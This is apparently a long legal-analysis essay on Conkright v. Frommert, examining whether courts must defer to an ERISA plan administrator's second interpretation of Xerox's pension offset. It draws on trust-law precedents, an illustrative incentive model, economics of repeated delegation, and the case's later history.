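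Thomas held that the method violated ERISA itself. When a plan that promises a set pension pays a lump sum instead, the two must be actuarially equivalent. If the employee later returns, the plan may subtract only the pension that the lump sum replaced, even if investments have since done well.

He illustrated this with a simpler plan that pays 1.5 percent of monthly salary for each year of service. An employee who leaves after ten years on $2,000 a month has earned a pension of $300 a month and takes its value in cash. She returns for twenty more years and finishes on $4,000 a month. The formula now gives her 1.5 percent × $4,000 × 30, or $1,800 a month. The plan may deduct the $300 it has already paid for, leaving $1,500. If it ignored her first ten years, she would get $1,200. The employer cannot deduct more than $300 by arguing that the old lump sum would now buy a larger pension.

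This method accounts for the time value of money. A lump sum paid at 45 has twenty years to earn interest before a pension begins at 65, and the actuary allows for that interest when converting the lump sum into an equivalent pension. The actuary fixes the assumptions about interest and life expectancy on the day of payment, so later changes in the stock market do not affect the deduction.

Roberts concluded that the Xerox plan could now mean one thing in California and another in New York. In California, Xerox would presumably make some allowance for interest, while under Larimer's ruling in New York it could make none. But deference would not have prevented the decision in *Miller*. Thomas was deciding what ERISA permits, a question of law that he reviewed de novo, and an administrator's power to interpret a plan does not extend to the statute. He also noted that the New York case presented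 different issues. When Xerox (2007) asked the Supreme Court to review *Miller*, it too described the conflict as one about the statute, saying that the Second Circuit had held that ERISA permits this kind of offset and the Ninth Circuit had held that it does not. The Court declined to hear the case.

Deference could still have brought the replacement methods closer together. Becker's fixed-interest offset, like the method in *Miller*, ignored later investment returns, and the ERISA Industry Committee and American Benefits Council treated the two as the same. If the New York courts had accepted Becker's reading, employees on both coasts would have faced much the same deduction from benefits earned before 1998. But Becker still wanted to use the phantom account for benefits earned later, and Greenfield and colleagues pointed out that the Ninth Circuit had already held that account unlawful.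 Even if the New York courts had accepted his whole proposal, the coasts would still have differed on those later benefits.

*Miller* also weakens the argument about predictability. The Ninth Circuit judges reached an answer that actuaries would recognize as orthodox, without deferring to anyone. Anyone who cites Judge Larimer to show that courts choose badly has to explain why the Ninth Circuit did better.

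Uniformity is still the best of the three arguments for deferring to a second reading. One administrator can apply one replacement method across the country, while judges in separate lawsuits cannot coordinate until a higher court settles the matter. A first error doesn't reduce this advantage, and the advantage doesn't depend on the administrator reading the plan especially well. Deference doesn't guarantee uniformity, however, because courts can still disagree about whether a reading is reasonable.

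Even so, ERISA does not require uniformity in every case. When a plan does not give its administrator discretion, judges interpret it afresh and may reach different results. Efficiency and predictability are not enough by themselves either, since they would then favor deference under every plan. These considerations matter here because Xerox wrote a plan that gave its administrator the power to interpret it. Roberts spent only a few lines on that clause, but the rest of his argument depends on it.

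### The limits of the ruling

The majority held that a court may not refuse to defer "simply because" it has found a previous related interpretation invalid. The word "simply" allows for other reasons, and Roberts gave two. A court may withdraw deference from an administrator who fails to exercise his discretion "honestly and fairly", for example by acting in bad faith. It may also do so after repeated errors. Roberts wrote that several erroneous interpretations of the same provision, even in good faith, "might well" show that an administrator was too incompetent to exercise his discretion fairly, and he dismissed as "overblown" the fear that administrators would try one reading after another.

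He did not say how many errors that would take. This limit also raises again a question that he had hoped to spare the courts and that Long and Stris had argued about. To count an administrator's errors about "the same plan provision", a judge must first decide whether two readings concern the same provision.

The second reading, like the first, must be reasonable. In *Court rules on deference for retirement plan administrators*, published on SCOTUSblog that week, Cicconi reported that under the majority's view of trust law a court should reject an administrator's construction only if someone showed bad faith. That overstates the ruling, because a court can reject an honest but unreasonable reading, and an honest administrator can lose deference after enough mistakes.

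### What the Court left open

The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the fixed-interest offset was reasonable or whether Xerox had given employees enough notice of it. At oral argument, Scalia, who later joined the majority, told Long that if the Second Circuit had rejected the phantom account because Xerox never told employees it would consider the time value of money, the same objection applied to Becker's replacement method. Long denied that the Second Circuit had gone so far. He argued that a summary need not explain every actuarial adjustment and that nobody expects to take out a twenty-year mortgage without paying interest. In a footnote, Roberts treated notice as a question about whether Becker's reading was lawful, separate from the standard of review, and left it to the lower courts.

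The majority also did not decide how closely an appeals court should review a trial judge who does choose the method. Xerox had raised this as its second question, but Roberts did not need to answer it after holding that Larimer should have deferred. Breyer, who did answer it, thought that Larimer had mainly been devising a fair remedy, not interpreting the plan, and that the Second Circuit was therefore right to review his choice only for abuse of discretion.

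## What does trust law say about a trustee who has already abused discretion?

Roberts relied on ERISA's purposes because he found trust law divided on what happens after a trustee abuses his discretion. Breyer thought trust law clearly allowed a judge to let the trustee choose again but did not require it. If Breyer was right, Larimer was entitled to choose an offset himself.

In a typical trust dispute, someone leaves money for a relative's support and lets a trustee decide how much to pay. The trustee pays nothing, or far too little, and a court finds this unreasonable. Either the trustee or the court must then set a proper amount.

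Bogan and Fu (2006) argue in the law review article *ERISA* that courts should not apply the law of gifts to benefits that employees have earned. A person who leaves money in trust owes the beneficiary nothing and can pick anyone to hand it out. An employer has promised the pension in return for work, and usually has to pay even if the fund runs short. But *Firestone* had already made trust law the starting point, and neither opinion in *Conkright* reconsidered that choice.

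### The treatises and the Restatements

Roberts and Breyer quoted two scholarly reference works on trust law, a treatise by Scott and Ascher and another by Bogert and Bogert. They also quoted the second and third Restatements of Trusts, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes the rules courts apply.

| Authority | What a court may do about a trustee's discretionary decision |
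|---|---|
| Restatement (Second) | Leave the decision alone unless the trustee abuses his discretion, and control a trustee who goes beyond reasonable judgment |
| Restatement (Third) | Step in to prevent misinterpretation or abuse, including an unreasonable decision made in good faith |
| Bogert and Bogert | Set the transaction aside, award damages, order a new decision under the court's rules, state the exact result, or set limits and leave the trustee leeway within them |
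| Scott and Ascher | Fix the amount if the trustee failed to act "honestly and fairly"; "ordinarily" return the choice if he mistook his duties or powers and the court has no reason to expect unfairness |

Everyone in the case agreed that a judge may take over from a dishonest trustee. They disagreed about a trustee who is honest but unreasonable. Roberts relied on Scott and Ascher, and added that a person who gives a trustee discretion would probably not want him to lose all of it over one good-faith mistake. Under Scott and Ascher's approach, he wrote, Larimer should not have taken the choice away from Xerox's administrator, because no lower court had found bad faith or a risk of future unfairness. But he acknowledged that the Restatement (Second) and Bogert and Bogert pointed the other way.

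Breyer saw no conflict because he read Scott and Ascher as describing what judges usually do, and Bogert and Bogert as listing everything they are allowed to do. The word "ordinarily" supports his reading, since it implies that judges sometimes keep the choice instead of returning it. He also quoted Scalia's dissent in *Glenn*, which recognized that courts may act when a "trustee had discretion but abused it". At oral argument in *Conkright*, Scalia told Xerox's lawyer, Long, "I can't believe that that's what the law is," but he still joined Roberts's opinion.

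Long replied that the Restatement should be read with Scott's treatise, because Scott was the chief drafter of the first two Restatements of Trusts and used matching section numbers in his treatise. That argument helps Xerox only if the treatise states a firm rule. In a 1988 edition that Breyer quoted, Scott and Fratcher wrote that a court "will interfere" when a trustee acts outside the bounds of reasonable judgment, even if his motives are proper.

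Roberts and Breyer also asked different questions. Roberts concluded that trust law did not *require* the Second Circuit's exception to deference. But the Second Circuit had held only that Judge Larimer did not have to defer, and a rule that leaves the choice to the judge is enough to support that holding. Breyer asked whether trust law required Larimer to defer, and found nothing that did.

### A Texas trustee who paid nothing

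Both opinions cite *State v. Rubion*, a 1957 decision of the Supreme Court of Texas. Nellie Hansley had left a house and some cash in trust for Ella, her granddaughter, whom she had adopted. Ella had epilepsy and was a patient in a state hospital. The trustee, Nellie's nephew John Rubion, was to support Ella "both in sickness and health" and would inherit whatever remained when Ella died.

Texas charged $60 a month for Ella's care. Rubion refused to pay any of it because he wanted to save the money for a convalescent home in case she was ever released. The trial judge accepted this as an exercise of his discretion. The Supreme Court of Texas held that Rubion had abused his discretion, since Ella might never leave the hospital and so might never benefit from the trust. The court did not find that Rubion had acted in bad faith, and noted that a trustee may not act arbitrarily "however pure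 may be his motives".

The court did not award Texas the full bill, however. By then the unpaid charges came to more than $6,300, and the trust had held only about $5,560 at the time of trial. Paying the full bill would have ended the trust when Ella might still have many years to live. Someone had to set a smaller amount after considering her health, her prospects of release and the size of the fund.

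The court found authority for letting the trustee, Rubion, decide again, for having the trial judge fix the amount, and for having the judge set a minimum and maximum and letting Rubion choose an amount within that range. Roberts quoted the court's summary of these options as perhaps the best description of how unclear trust law was.

But the court did not consider which line of authority was correct. It told the trial judge to set the payments, because Rubion had already abused his discretion and the alternatives "might well entail further litigation". This looks more like a choice among permitted remedies than a response to conflicting rules. It also runs against Roberts's argument about efficiency. He expected deference to shorten the Xerox case, while the Texas judges expected that letting Rubion decide again would prolong theirs.

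### The cases in the majority's footnote

Roberts answered Breyer in a footnote citing five decisions in which, he said, courts had left the choice to the trustee. The decisions were *Eaton* and *Hanford* (New Hampshire), *Marre* (California), *Sullivan* (Nebraska) and *Finch* (North Carolina).

The Supreme Court of California's *Estate of Marre* (1941) gives him little help. Angela Marre had left property in trust for the support and education of her grandson, Stephen Piuma, and her trustees were to decide how much of the income he needed. She died in 1933, but the trustees did not receive the property until after a court decree in December 1937. They refused to pay Stephen's expenses from the intervening years because they believed any such payment would be improper. A trial judge ordered them to pay $650.

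In *Marre*, the Supreme Court of California agreed that Stephen was entitled to support from the date of his grandmother's death, but held that the trustees should set the amount. Roberts quoted the general rule that courts leave discretion to trustees unless they abuse it, then used an ellipsis before quoting the court's conclusion. The omitted text includes the court's reason, which was that the trustees had never tried to set an amount, so "there could be no abuse of discretion in this regard". *Marre* therefore does not show what a court must do after trustees have abused their discretion.

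Breyer argued that in *Eaton*, *Sullivan* and *Finch*, the trustee had not yet exercised judgment on the matter and the court told him to do so, whereas Xerox's administrator wanted a second chance. Greenfield and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in the government's brief. A trustee who has already set an unreasonable amount has given the court some reason to doubt how he would use his power, while one who wrongly thought he had no power to pay has not.

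The distinction is sensible, but the North Carolina Court of Appeals' decision in *Finch v. Wachovia Bank & Trust Co., NA* (2003) does not fit it neatly. An 83-year-old widow asked her trustee, Wachovia, for enough to cover $116,400 a year in expenses, including $28,000 for gifts to family, church and charities. The trust allowed payments for her "reasonable needs", which Wachovia decided did not cover gifts. The trial judge called that an abuse of discretion and ordered the bank to work out a reasonable yearly sum for gifts. According to Roberts, the appeals court agreed that Wachovia had abused its discretion but set aside the order because it would "strip discretion from the trustee".

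*Finch* is closer to the Xerox case than Breyer acknowledged. He pointed out that Wachovia, the trustee in *Finch*, had never decided how much to allow for gifts. But Wachovia had misread its instructions, and it kept its discretion even after a court found an abuse. Failing to use judgment can itself be an abuse. Bogan and Fu quote a comment in the Restatement (Second) that lists this failure alongside dishonesty and unreasonable decisions, and the North Carolina General Statutes' *Discretionary powers; tax savings* (2005) contains a similar rule.

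Other courts have fixed payments even though the trustee had never set an amount. Rubion had not set one for Ella's hospital care. In *Colton v. Colton* (1888), an executor denied that a will had created a trust for certain relatives. The U.S. Supreme Court held that it had and, without finding bad faith, told the lower courts to decide what the relatives should receive. So whether a court sets the amount itself does not depend only on whether the trustee has already had a chance to do so.

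Roberts's best authority is *Hanford v. Clancy* (1936). A trial judge had awarded Massachusetts more than the entire value of a trust fund for the care of a mental patient. The New Hampshire Supreme Court reversed, saying that a judge may set the bounds of reasonableness but is not "in any sense, a substitute trustee". If more than one payment was reasonable, the choice was the trustee's. Greenfield and colleagues conceded that the court had applied this rule even to a trustee who had acted unreasonably, but called the remark dicta, meaning the court did not need it to decide the case. Breyer added that the New Hampshire judges would have had the lower court seek the removal of an unreasonable trustee.

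*Eaton*, decided ten years earlier in the same state, contains similar language about substitute trustees. But the Texas court in *Rubion* cited *Eaton* and *Sullivan* for the middle course, in which a judge sets limits and the trustee chooses within them. That course still gives the trustee more freedom than Larimer gave Xerox's administrator. The Texas court cited *Hanford* for letting the trustee decide again, and an earlier edition of Scott's treatise for letting the judge set the amount. Roberts left out the citations when he quoted the passage.

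### Which reading fits better?

Breyer also went through the seven cases that Scott and Ascher cite for the passage Roberts relied on. He found that three recognize that a court may act after an abuse of discretion, three did not involve an alleged abuse, and in the last the court saw no need to control the trustees. One of the first three was *Estate of Ferrall*, in which a California appeals court reversed an order for $400 a month. The Supreme Court of California later explained that the lower court had needed proof and findings of "fraud, bad faith or abuse of discretion". The "or" allows a court to step in without finding dishonesty.

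Another of the seven, *Old Colony Trust v. Rodd* (1970), is perhaps the closest to the Xerox case. Greenfield and colleagues explain that the trustee had made unreasonably low payments because he misunderstood the standard he had to apply. The Massachusetts court corrected the standard and let him decide again. But Greenfield and colleagues also list seven cases, from Iowa, Maine, Missouri, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, West Virginia and Wisconsin, in which courts fixed the amount themselves after a trustee had set it unreasonably low.

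Breyer's reading explains most of this. If judges may either return the choice or make it themselves, then *Rodd* and *Rubion* can both be right. One would expect a rule that gives judges discretion to produce different outcomes, though Roberts treated them as evidence that the rule was unclear. *Hanford* is a real exception, and *Eaton* partly supports it. But even New Hampshire's cases are inconsistent, since Greenfield and colleagues' list includes a 1912 case from that state.

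Still, the word "ordinarily" also limits Breyer's argument. Courts usually return the decision to an honest trustee, so a judge who keeps it should have a reason. Greenfield and colleagues thought an earlier abuse in making the same decision could be reason enough. Breyer pointed to the notice problem with the fixed-interest offset, and had suggested at oral argument that the administrator's second proposal "very closely resembled" the first. Those are plausible reasons, but Larimer never framed his ruling as a decision about whether to trust the administrator again. The Court could have sent the case back for him to make that decision, but instead it held that the earlier error alone could not justify refusing to defer.

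Breyer objected that, even if trust law were difficult, the Court should have tried to work out an answer consistent with it. He knew of no other case in which the Court had set trust law aside as unclear and built a rule only on ERISA's purposes, which he thought supported both sides. Roberts cited an earlier decision in which the Court had said that trust law "does not tell the entire story".

The old cases also differ from *Conkright* in what the trustee was deciding. The judges in *Marre* and *Rubion* read the wills for themselves, and the dispute about discretion was over how much to pay. In *Eaton v. Eaton* (1926), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire likewise treated the meaning of the beneficiary's "family" as a question about the document. Xerox's administrator, by contrast, had discretion to interpret the plan itself. Larimer therefore had to override the administrator's reading of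 the plan to choose an offset, whereas a judge can set a monthly allowance without overriding the trustee's reading of the trust.

### Interpreting the plan or repairing the harm

Breyer's view that Larimer was mainly devising a remedy offers an answer to that difficulty. A judge devising a remedy decides what would fairly correct a violation that a court has already found, rather than what Section 9.6 means, and may choose an amount that no clause specifies. Larimer could therefore adopt the nominal offset as a fair remedy even if it was not the best reading of the plan.

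Whether a court treats the task as interpretation or remedy affects who decides, both at trial and on appeal. If the task is interpretation, the administrator can claim deference under the plan's grant of authority, and an appeals court reviews a judge's own reading de novo. If the task is remedial, the trial judge has discretion, and an appeals court reviews only for abuse of that discretion.

Xerox's second question was whether the Second Circuit should have deferred to Larimer. Greenfield and colleagues agreed with Xerox that appeals courts review plan interpretation de novo, even when a trial judge interprets the plan while fashioning a remedy. But they defended the Second Circuit's lenient review, arguing that Larimer had relied on fairness because the plan's terms gave no usable answer. They compared this to cases in which courts modify a trust whose original terms can no longer be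 carried out.

Several justices found the distinction puzzling. Alito asked why Larimer was not simply deciding what the plan meant, and Stris, for the employees, called this "the most difficult question in this case". He replied that the Second Circuit could have ordered the nominal offset in 2006 but, out of consideration for Xerox, had sent the case back so that Larimer could ask whether fairness called for some adjustment. When the government's lawyer described the task as filling a gap in the plan, Scalia said that courts "interpret gaps in documents all the time".

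Xerox also argued from the statute that any award had to come from the plan's terms, because the employees had sued under a provision that lets participants recover benefits "under the terms of the plan". Breyer answered that the provision defines what employees may claim but does not limit how a court may remedy a violation. Greenfield and colleagues added that ERISA overrides plan terms that conflict with it. A court may therefore have to reject a reading that fits the plan's words and calculate the benefit another way.

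The record supports calling Larimer's decision either a remedy or an interpretation. The Second Circuit had told him to craft a remedy, but he described his work as interpretation, and Breyer acknowledged that both lower courts had used language supporting each description.

Much depends on whether Xerox had given employees enough notice of a fixed-interest deduction, a question the majority left open. If it had not, ERISA ruled out the administrator's second reading as well as his first, and Larimer had good reason to devise a fair substitute. If it had, Section 9.6 could still supply a lawful method, and choosing one looks much more like interpretation.

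## Does a promised second chance encourage self-serving first readings?

Breyer rested his dissent mainly on trust law, but he also thought the majority had misjudged its rule's practical effects. An administrator who knows that a court will defer to his second reading has less to lose by making the first one too favorable to the employer. Breyer also expected the rule to reward vague drafting and to give the parties a new issue to litigate in cases that already took too long.

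### Breyer's "one free shot"

Breyer wrote that the majority's approach would encourage administrators to take "one free shot" at a reading that favors the employer. Greenfield and colleagues had made the argument more fully in the government's brief. They argued that an administrator's duty to act solely in the interests of participants would be much weaker if courts always had to defer to a fallback reading. An administrator could start with a reading that was unreasonably hard on employees, knowing that he could propose a more reasonable one if somebody sued and won.

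The argument applies even to an administrator who acts in good faith. Someone who works for the employer may find the employer's reading persuasive, and if he faces no penalty for getting it wrong the first time, he may spend less effort looking for its weaknesses.

The rule might also affect how employers draft plans. Breyer thought they would write ambiguous ones because they expected repeated chances to interpret them. Greenfield and colleagues pointed out that ERISA requires clear disclosure partly to stop an employer from writing a vague plan and then cutting its costs with a reading that employees could not have foreseen. Ordinary Firestone deference already rewards vagueness to some extent, because a vague clause gives the administrator more reasonable readings to choose from. A second chance increases the reward, because an administrator whose first reading is rejected as unreasonable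 can still choose the reasonable reading he likes best, whereas a clear clause would leave him only one.

Greenfield and colleagues also expected some employees to stop suing. An employee who defeats the administrator's reading wants a higher pension, but she may win only the right to argue about his next reading. Before filing, she would have to consider whether she could also defeat interpretations that he had not yet put forward. The government's lawyer opened with the same concerns at oral argument. (Cicconi, in *Court considers deference to ERISA plan administrators*, reported him as warning that employers would be discouraged from establishing plans. In the transcript, he says that they would be less likely to draft clear ones.)

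Breyer called the majority's rule "impractical" partly because a judge may have to decide whether a mistake was honest. A judge can usually tell from the plan and the administrator's explanation whether a reading is reasonable, but may need testimony and internal correspondence to tell whether the administrator believed it. Breyer worried that such disputes, and the appeals that followed, would slow these cases further, and people near retirement have less time to wait than a company does.

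The Xerox case is weak evidence for the "free shot." Xerox told the Court that its administrator had applied the phantom account since the early 1980s, before *Firestone* settled when an administrator receives deference. At oral argument, Long said that the instruction to use it had been missing from the plan for only three months, while Stris said five years. On either account, the administrator was continuing an old method, and nothing suggests he did so because he expected another chance. Stris did accuse Xerox of acting strategically, but he was objecting to its choice to defend a single reading in the first round and produce an alternative only after losing.

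Breyer's objection is therefore a prediction about other administrators. He claimed only that the predicted effects at least offset the advantages the majority saw in deference, and that policy arguments on both sides gave the Court less guidance than trust law did.

### "All this is overblown"

At oral argument, Alito returned to Scalia's worry about sending "Sam" back again and again, and asked Long how many "shots" an administrator would get if nobody showed bad faith. Long gave no number, but said the administrator should keep the choice as long as he had some discretion left under the court's ruling and there was no reason to think he would use it dishonestly or unfairly.

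Under that answer, the number of attempts depends on how many readings the clause allows. Each ruling eliminates one reading and perhaps others like it, so the process eventually ends, but an administrator could start with the reading he likes best and work down to the ones he likes less. Greenfield and colleagues described this as a potentially unlimited number of "bites at the interpretation apple".

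Roberts relied here on the limits of his ruling: bad faith or repeated errors can end deference, and every reading has to be reasonable.

These limits work better against a third or fourth reading than against the first. An administrator who may lose his discretion after several errors has a reason to be careful with his second reading, but not with his first, because the majority expressly allowed administrators to keep their discretion after one honest error. The second reading must be reasonable, which limits what he can gain from it, but by then he has already benefited from the chance that nobody would challenge the first.

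Roberts's own rule offers a better reply, though he did not spell it out. The rule protects honest mistakes, and an administrator who knowingly adopts an unreasonable reading, planning to retreat if he loses, has not made one. In practice, though, employees would have to prove his intent, and he can usually say that he found the pension plan confusing, as many people would. The exception for bad faith also does not cover an administrator who was only careless, or too ready to agree with his employer.

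The government had trouble explaining when a court should stop deferring. Its lawyer told the justices that a court could refuse to defer without finding bad faith, because an unreasonable first reading suggested that the administrator might act unreasonably again. Justice Anthony Kennedy imagined himself as a trial judge who wanted to defer in one case but not in another, and said he was "still not sure of the standard". Breyer suggested a middle course, requiring the judge to read the administrator's opinion and take it "for what it's worth". The government's lawyer replied that any responsible judge would do that. Under this approach, an administrator who has lost once cannot count on getting his way the next time, but a good second proposal may still persuade the judge.

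### A small model of the administrator's choice

A small model, which is the writer's own and uses invented numbers, helps show when the two rules would lead an administrator to behave differently. Suppose an aggressive reading of a clause saves the plan 100, and a fair reading, which any court would uphold, saves 60. If a judge chooses the reading instead, the plan saves 20. Let *p* be the chance that employees challenge the aggressive reading and a court strikes it down.

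Suppose an administrator starts with an aggressive reading, which a court rejects with probability *p*. If he keeps deference after a rejection, he falls back on the fair reading, and his expected saving is 100(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 100 − 40*p*. If he loses deference, the judge chooses the reading, and his expected saving is 100(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, or 100 − 80*p*. Starting with the fair reading saves 60 under either rule.

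| Chance of defeat, *p* | Aggressive reading, deference continues | Aggressive reading, deference ends | Fair reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98 | 96 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| 1.00 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

With continued deference, the aggressive reading never does worse than the fair one, even if the employees are certain to win. Without it, the aggressive reading becomes the worse choice once *p* exceeds 0.5. So Breyer was right about the direction of the incentive. But when *p* is 0.05, the rules differ by only 2, and an administrator who cares only about money will read the clause aggressively under both.

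The administrator is deterred in the third column only because the judge chooses something worse for the plan than a fair reading. If the judge would also have arrived at 60, the administrator loses nothing by losing deference. The risk of a result like the nominal offset, which Roberts complained was unforeseeable, is what would make an administrator cautious.

The table also makes the two opinions look further apart than they are. Its third column overstates Breyer's position, because he would have let the judge decide whether to defer again. Let *d* be the chance that the judge does not defer. The expected saving is then 100 − (40 + 40*d*)*p*, and the aggressive reading is the worse choice once *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *d*). If the judge is as likely to defer as not, that threshold is about 0.67. The formula also covers Roberts's exception for bad faith, with *d* as the chance that the employees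 can prove it. If they would succeed one time in four, the threshold is 0.8.

Roberts has a better answer to the worry that an administrator will try one unreasonable reading after another. Suppose the administrator has already lost once and is considering a second unreasonable reading, which would save 80. If he may always try again, he risks nothing, because he can still fall back on the fair reading, which saves 60. But suppose a second error lets the judge choose the reading, which would reduce the saving to 20. His expected saving is then 80 − 60*q*, where *q* is the chance that the court rejects his second reading, and he should prefer the fair one if *q* exceeds one third. The employees are already in court, so *q* does not depend on whether anyone decides to sue. A limit on repeated errors can therefore restrain the second reading even if few people would ever have challenged the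 first. The administrator has to believe the limit will be enforced, though, and Roberts wrote only that several errors "might well" be enough to end deference.

### Fees, interest and the decision to sue

A defeat usually costs the plan or the employer more than the benefit itself. Suppose it also costs 40 in legal fees and damage to the employer's reputation. The aggressive reading then becomes the worse choice once *p* exceeds 0.5 with continued deference, or one third without it. When defeats are rare, these added costs must be much larger to deter an administrator. If *p* is 0.05, they would have to exceed 760 with continued deference and 720 without it. An employer's reputation may suffer before any defeat if rehired employees compare their pension estimates and warn others not to come back. That would discourage aggressive readings under both rules.

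Interest can work the other way. If the plan pays the employees their 40 ten years late, without interest, and money earns 5 percent a year, the payment costs about 25 in today's terms. An administrator who was sure to lose would still save about 75, compared with 60 for the fair reading. Breyer counted delay as a burden on the courts' work and on employees, but it can be profitable for the plan unless the judge adds interest to the award. The gain is smaller in a pension case if the employees are still working and most of their payments are not yet due.

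The model has so far treated *p* as fixed, but the rule on deference also affects whether employees sue. Suppose a lawsuit costs them 30 and they have a 60 percent chance of defeating the aggressive reading. If deference continues, winning brings them 40, so a lawsuit is worth 24 on average. That is less than it costs, so they don't sue, and the administrator keeps his full 100. If the judge would choose the new reading, winning brings them 80 and a lawsuit is worth 48, so they sue. The administrator can then expect only 52 from the aggressive reading and should choose the fair one. Greenfield and colleagues raised this concern about employees giving up on the courts, and it makes the case against automatic deference considerably stronger than the table does.

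Attorney's fees, which ERISA allows a judge to award, could also get the employees into court. If the plan had to pay the employees' 30 whenever they won, their expected cost would fall to 12, and they would sue even if deference continued. The administrator's expected saving from the aggressive reading would then be 100 − 0.6 × (40 + 30), or 58, slightly less than the fair reading gives him. With these numbers, a reliable award of fees has much the same effect as taking deference away, but it leaves the administrator free to choose the replacement reading.

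How much this matters depends on the real value of *p*, and neither Roberts nor Breyer gave figures for it. Sean Anderson's *ERISA Benefits Litigation* (2012), a statistical study of federal benefits cases from 2006 to 2010, found that more than 60 percent were long-term disability claims, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Long-term disability claims dominate benefits litigation, study says*. The study counts lawsuits, so it leaves out everyone who accepted a denial without suing, and *p* cannot be calculated without them. A success rate from benefits litigation in general may not apply to the Xerox dispute either, because those cases are mostly disability claims. Many of these depend on one person's medical condition, whereas the Xerox formula affected a whole group of employees in the same way.

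The history of the phantom account suggests that *p* can be low for a long time. Xerox's administrator had used it for nearly twenty years when the Second Circuit first ruled against it, in *Layaou*. Employees are unlikely to challenge a deduction they don't know about. A plan or summary that leaves out the method therefore makes an aggressive reading harder to notice as well as easier to defend.

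### Repeated delegation in economics

Economists have studied how much bad judgment someone should tolerate from a person with different interests. In *Repeated delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2020) consider a principal, such as a head office, that relies on a biased agent, such as a division manager, to assess projects. In each round, the principal either freezes spending, which leaves both with nothing, or lets the agent decide whether to adopt that round's project. The principal wants only good projects, but the agent wants to adopt them all.

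The principal can reward the agent for turning down a bad project today by allowing some bad projects later. But she cannot commit to rewarding him indefinitely. Lipnowski and Ramos show that the best arrangements are two-stage budgets, under which the agent loses autonomy over time. In the 2018 version of the paper, they relate this to organizations that become more conservative as they mature, earning less revenue but a higher yield.

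The result gives a different reason for tolerating failures, though it does not establish how many should end trust. Roberts would forgive one error because people make mistakes, while the principal in this model tolerates bad projects to encourage restraint. This works only if the agent's future freedom depends on what he does now. If an administrator would get a second chance however carelessly he made his first reading, that chance gives him no reason for restraint.

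Taking freedom away also has a downside. Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014), in *The Burden of Past Promises*, model an owner who benefits from delegating only if her employee chooses the project she prefers, and who cannot see whether that project was available. As the relationship continues, the firm moves from flexibility to rigidity and its profits decline. Martellini and Menzio study a biased agent who makes hiring decisions. In their best scheme, the principal disciplines him by adjusting the probability that she will take the decision away, and once she does, she keeps it permanently. That probability resembles *d* in the model above, and it fits Breyer's discretionary approach better than a rule that always preserves deference or always ends it.

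These comparisons have limits. A judge does not profit from good readings as an owner profits from good projects, and the administrator's power comes from the plan, not from the judge. A judge can also examine a reading directly, whereas Lipnowski and Ramos's principal depends on the agent's assessment. The Supreme Court can bind lower courts to a rule in advance, but *Repeated delegation* has no such commitment, as *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026) notes in comparing the two models.

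*Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* describes a sequence closer to the one in the Xerox case. The principal makes one decision before a public but imperfect review of a project and another after it. The agent knows the project's quality from the start, and the principal can use the coming review to get him to reveal it early. A court ruling between two readings of a plan could have a similar effect on the first reading, but only if losing changes what the administrator may do next.

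Second chances do not always favor the agent, however. In *Art of Waiting* (2023), an agent proposes projects until the principal accepts one. He is tempted to hold back projects she would like, hoping she will settle for his favorite. Yet if he can make proposals in very quick succession, there is an equilibrium in which she does as well as if she could commit herself in advance. A court could likewise keep rejecting unreasonable readings until it received a fair one. But an administrator's proposals come months or years apart, with appeals in between, and the employees bear the delay.

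## What became of the second interpretation after 2010?

After the Supreme Court ruled, the Second Circuit returned the case to Larimer without comment. He had to decide whether the fixed-interest offset was reasonable, a question he had not asked in 2007. Becker proposed the same method as in 2006. The employees wanted Larimer to reinstate the nominal offset on other grounds or, failing that, to treat them as new hires.

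### Larimer defers

On November 17, 2011, Larimer accepted Becker's method. He noted that in 2007 he had tried to follow the Second Circuit's suggestion about equitable principles, and that the Supreme Court's majority had "wagged its collective finger and said 'No.'" He now thought he should accept the administrator's approach unless it was "patently unreasonable". That standard is more deferential to the administrator than Roberts's test, which requires a reading to be reasonable.

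Larimer thought the method passed easily because it allowed for the time value of money and the plan already used the federal pension insurer's rates to turn account balances into annuities. A federal trial court in California had also approved Becker's approach in September 2010, after the Ninth Circuit sent *Miller* back. For the next two years, trial courts on both coasts agreed on the method, much as the advocates of uniformity had hoped.

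The employees' expert proposed an alternative that also allowed for interest. It would have deducted the pension each person had earned on first leaving Xerox, instead of an annuity based on the payout. Larimer called this "arguably reasonable" but found Becker's reading at least as reasonable, so it prevailed.

He also rejected the complaint about notice. He reasoned that Xerox had always told employees in its documents that some offset would apply, and that a summary need not explain every calculation. He added that employees could not reasonably have expected a deduction without interest, and quoted Roberts's remark about actuarial "heresy", though that remark concerned actuaries' expectations, not employees'.

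Eighteen employees lost their claims altogether because they had signed releases in return for up to 52 weeks of continued salary. The Second Circuit had held in 2008 that the releases were enforceable.

### Two employees and an "absurd" result

The Second Circuit overturned Larimer's decision on December 23, 2013. Judge Rosemary Pooler, writing for the court, agreed with Xerox that Becker was answering a new question and that his answer deserved Firestone deference. She found Becker's interpretation unreasonable even with that deference, and even though she reviewed Larimer's acceptance of it only for abuse of discretion.

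Pooler compared two imaginary employees with the same highest average salary. Employee 1 works at Xerox from 1960 to 1970, returns in 1980 and stays until 2005. Employee 2 joins in 1980 and also stays until 2005. The pension formula credits Employee 1 with 35 years and Employee 2 with 25, but Becker then subtracts the annuity value of Employee 1's old payout. Pooler wrote that this would leave Employee 1 with the smaller pension. She called the result "absurd and contradictory" because a deduction that represented a benefit he had already received should not leave him worse off than a new employee.

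Pooler gave no salaries, payout or interest rate, and the outcome depends on all three. The plan counts no more than thirty years of service, a limit she mentioned in a footnote but did not apply to the example. Suppose both employees average $50,000 in salary, a figure assumed here for illustration. Employee 2's pension is $17,500 a year. Employee 1's is $21,000 before the deduction, so he does worse only if Becker deducts more than $3,500.

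Suppose also that Employee 1 left in 1970 with $5,000 and turns 65 in 2005. At a fixed rate of 8.5 percent, his payout grows to about $86,900. Under Breyer's simplified 5 percent conversion, Becker's method would deduct about $4,300 a year, leaving Employee 1 about $800 behind Employee 2. If the fixed rate were 5 percent instead, the deduction would be about $1,400, and Employee 1 would be about $2,100 ahead. Becker's method can therefore penalize earlier service, but it does not always do so.

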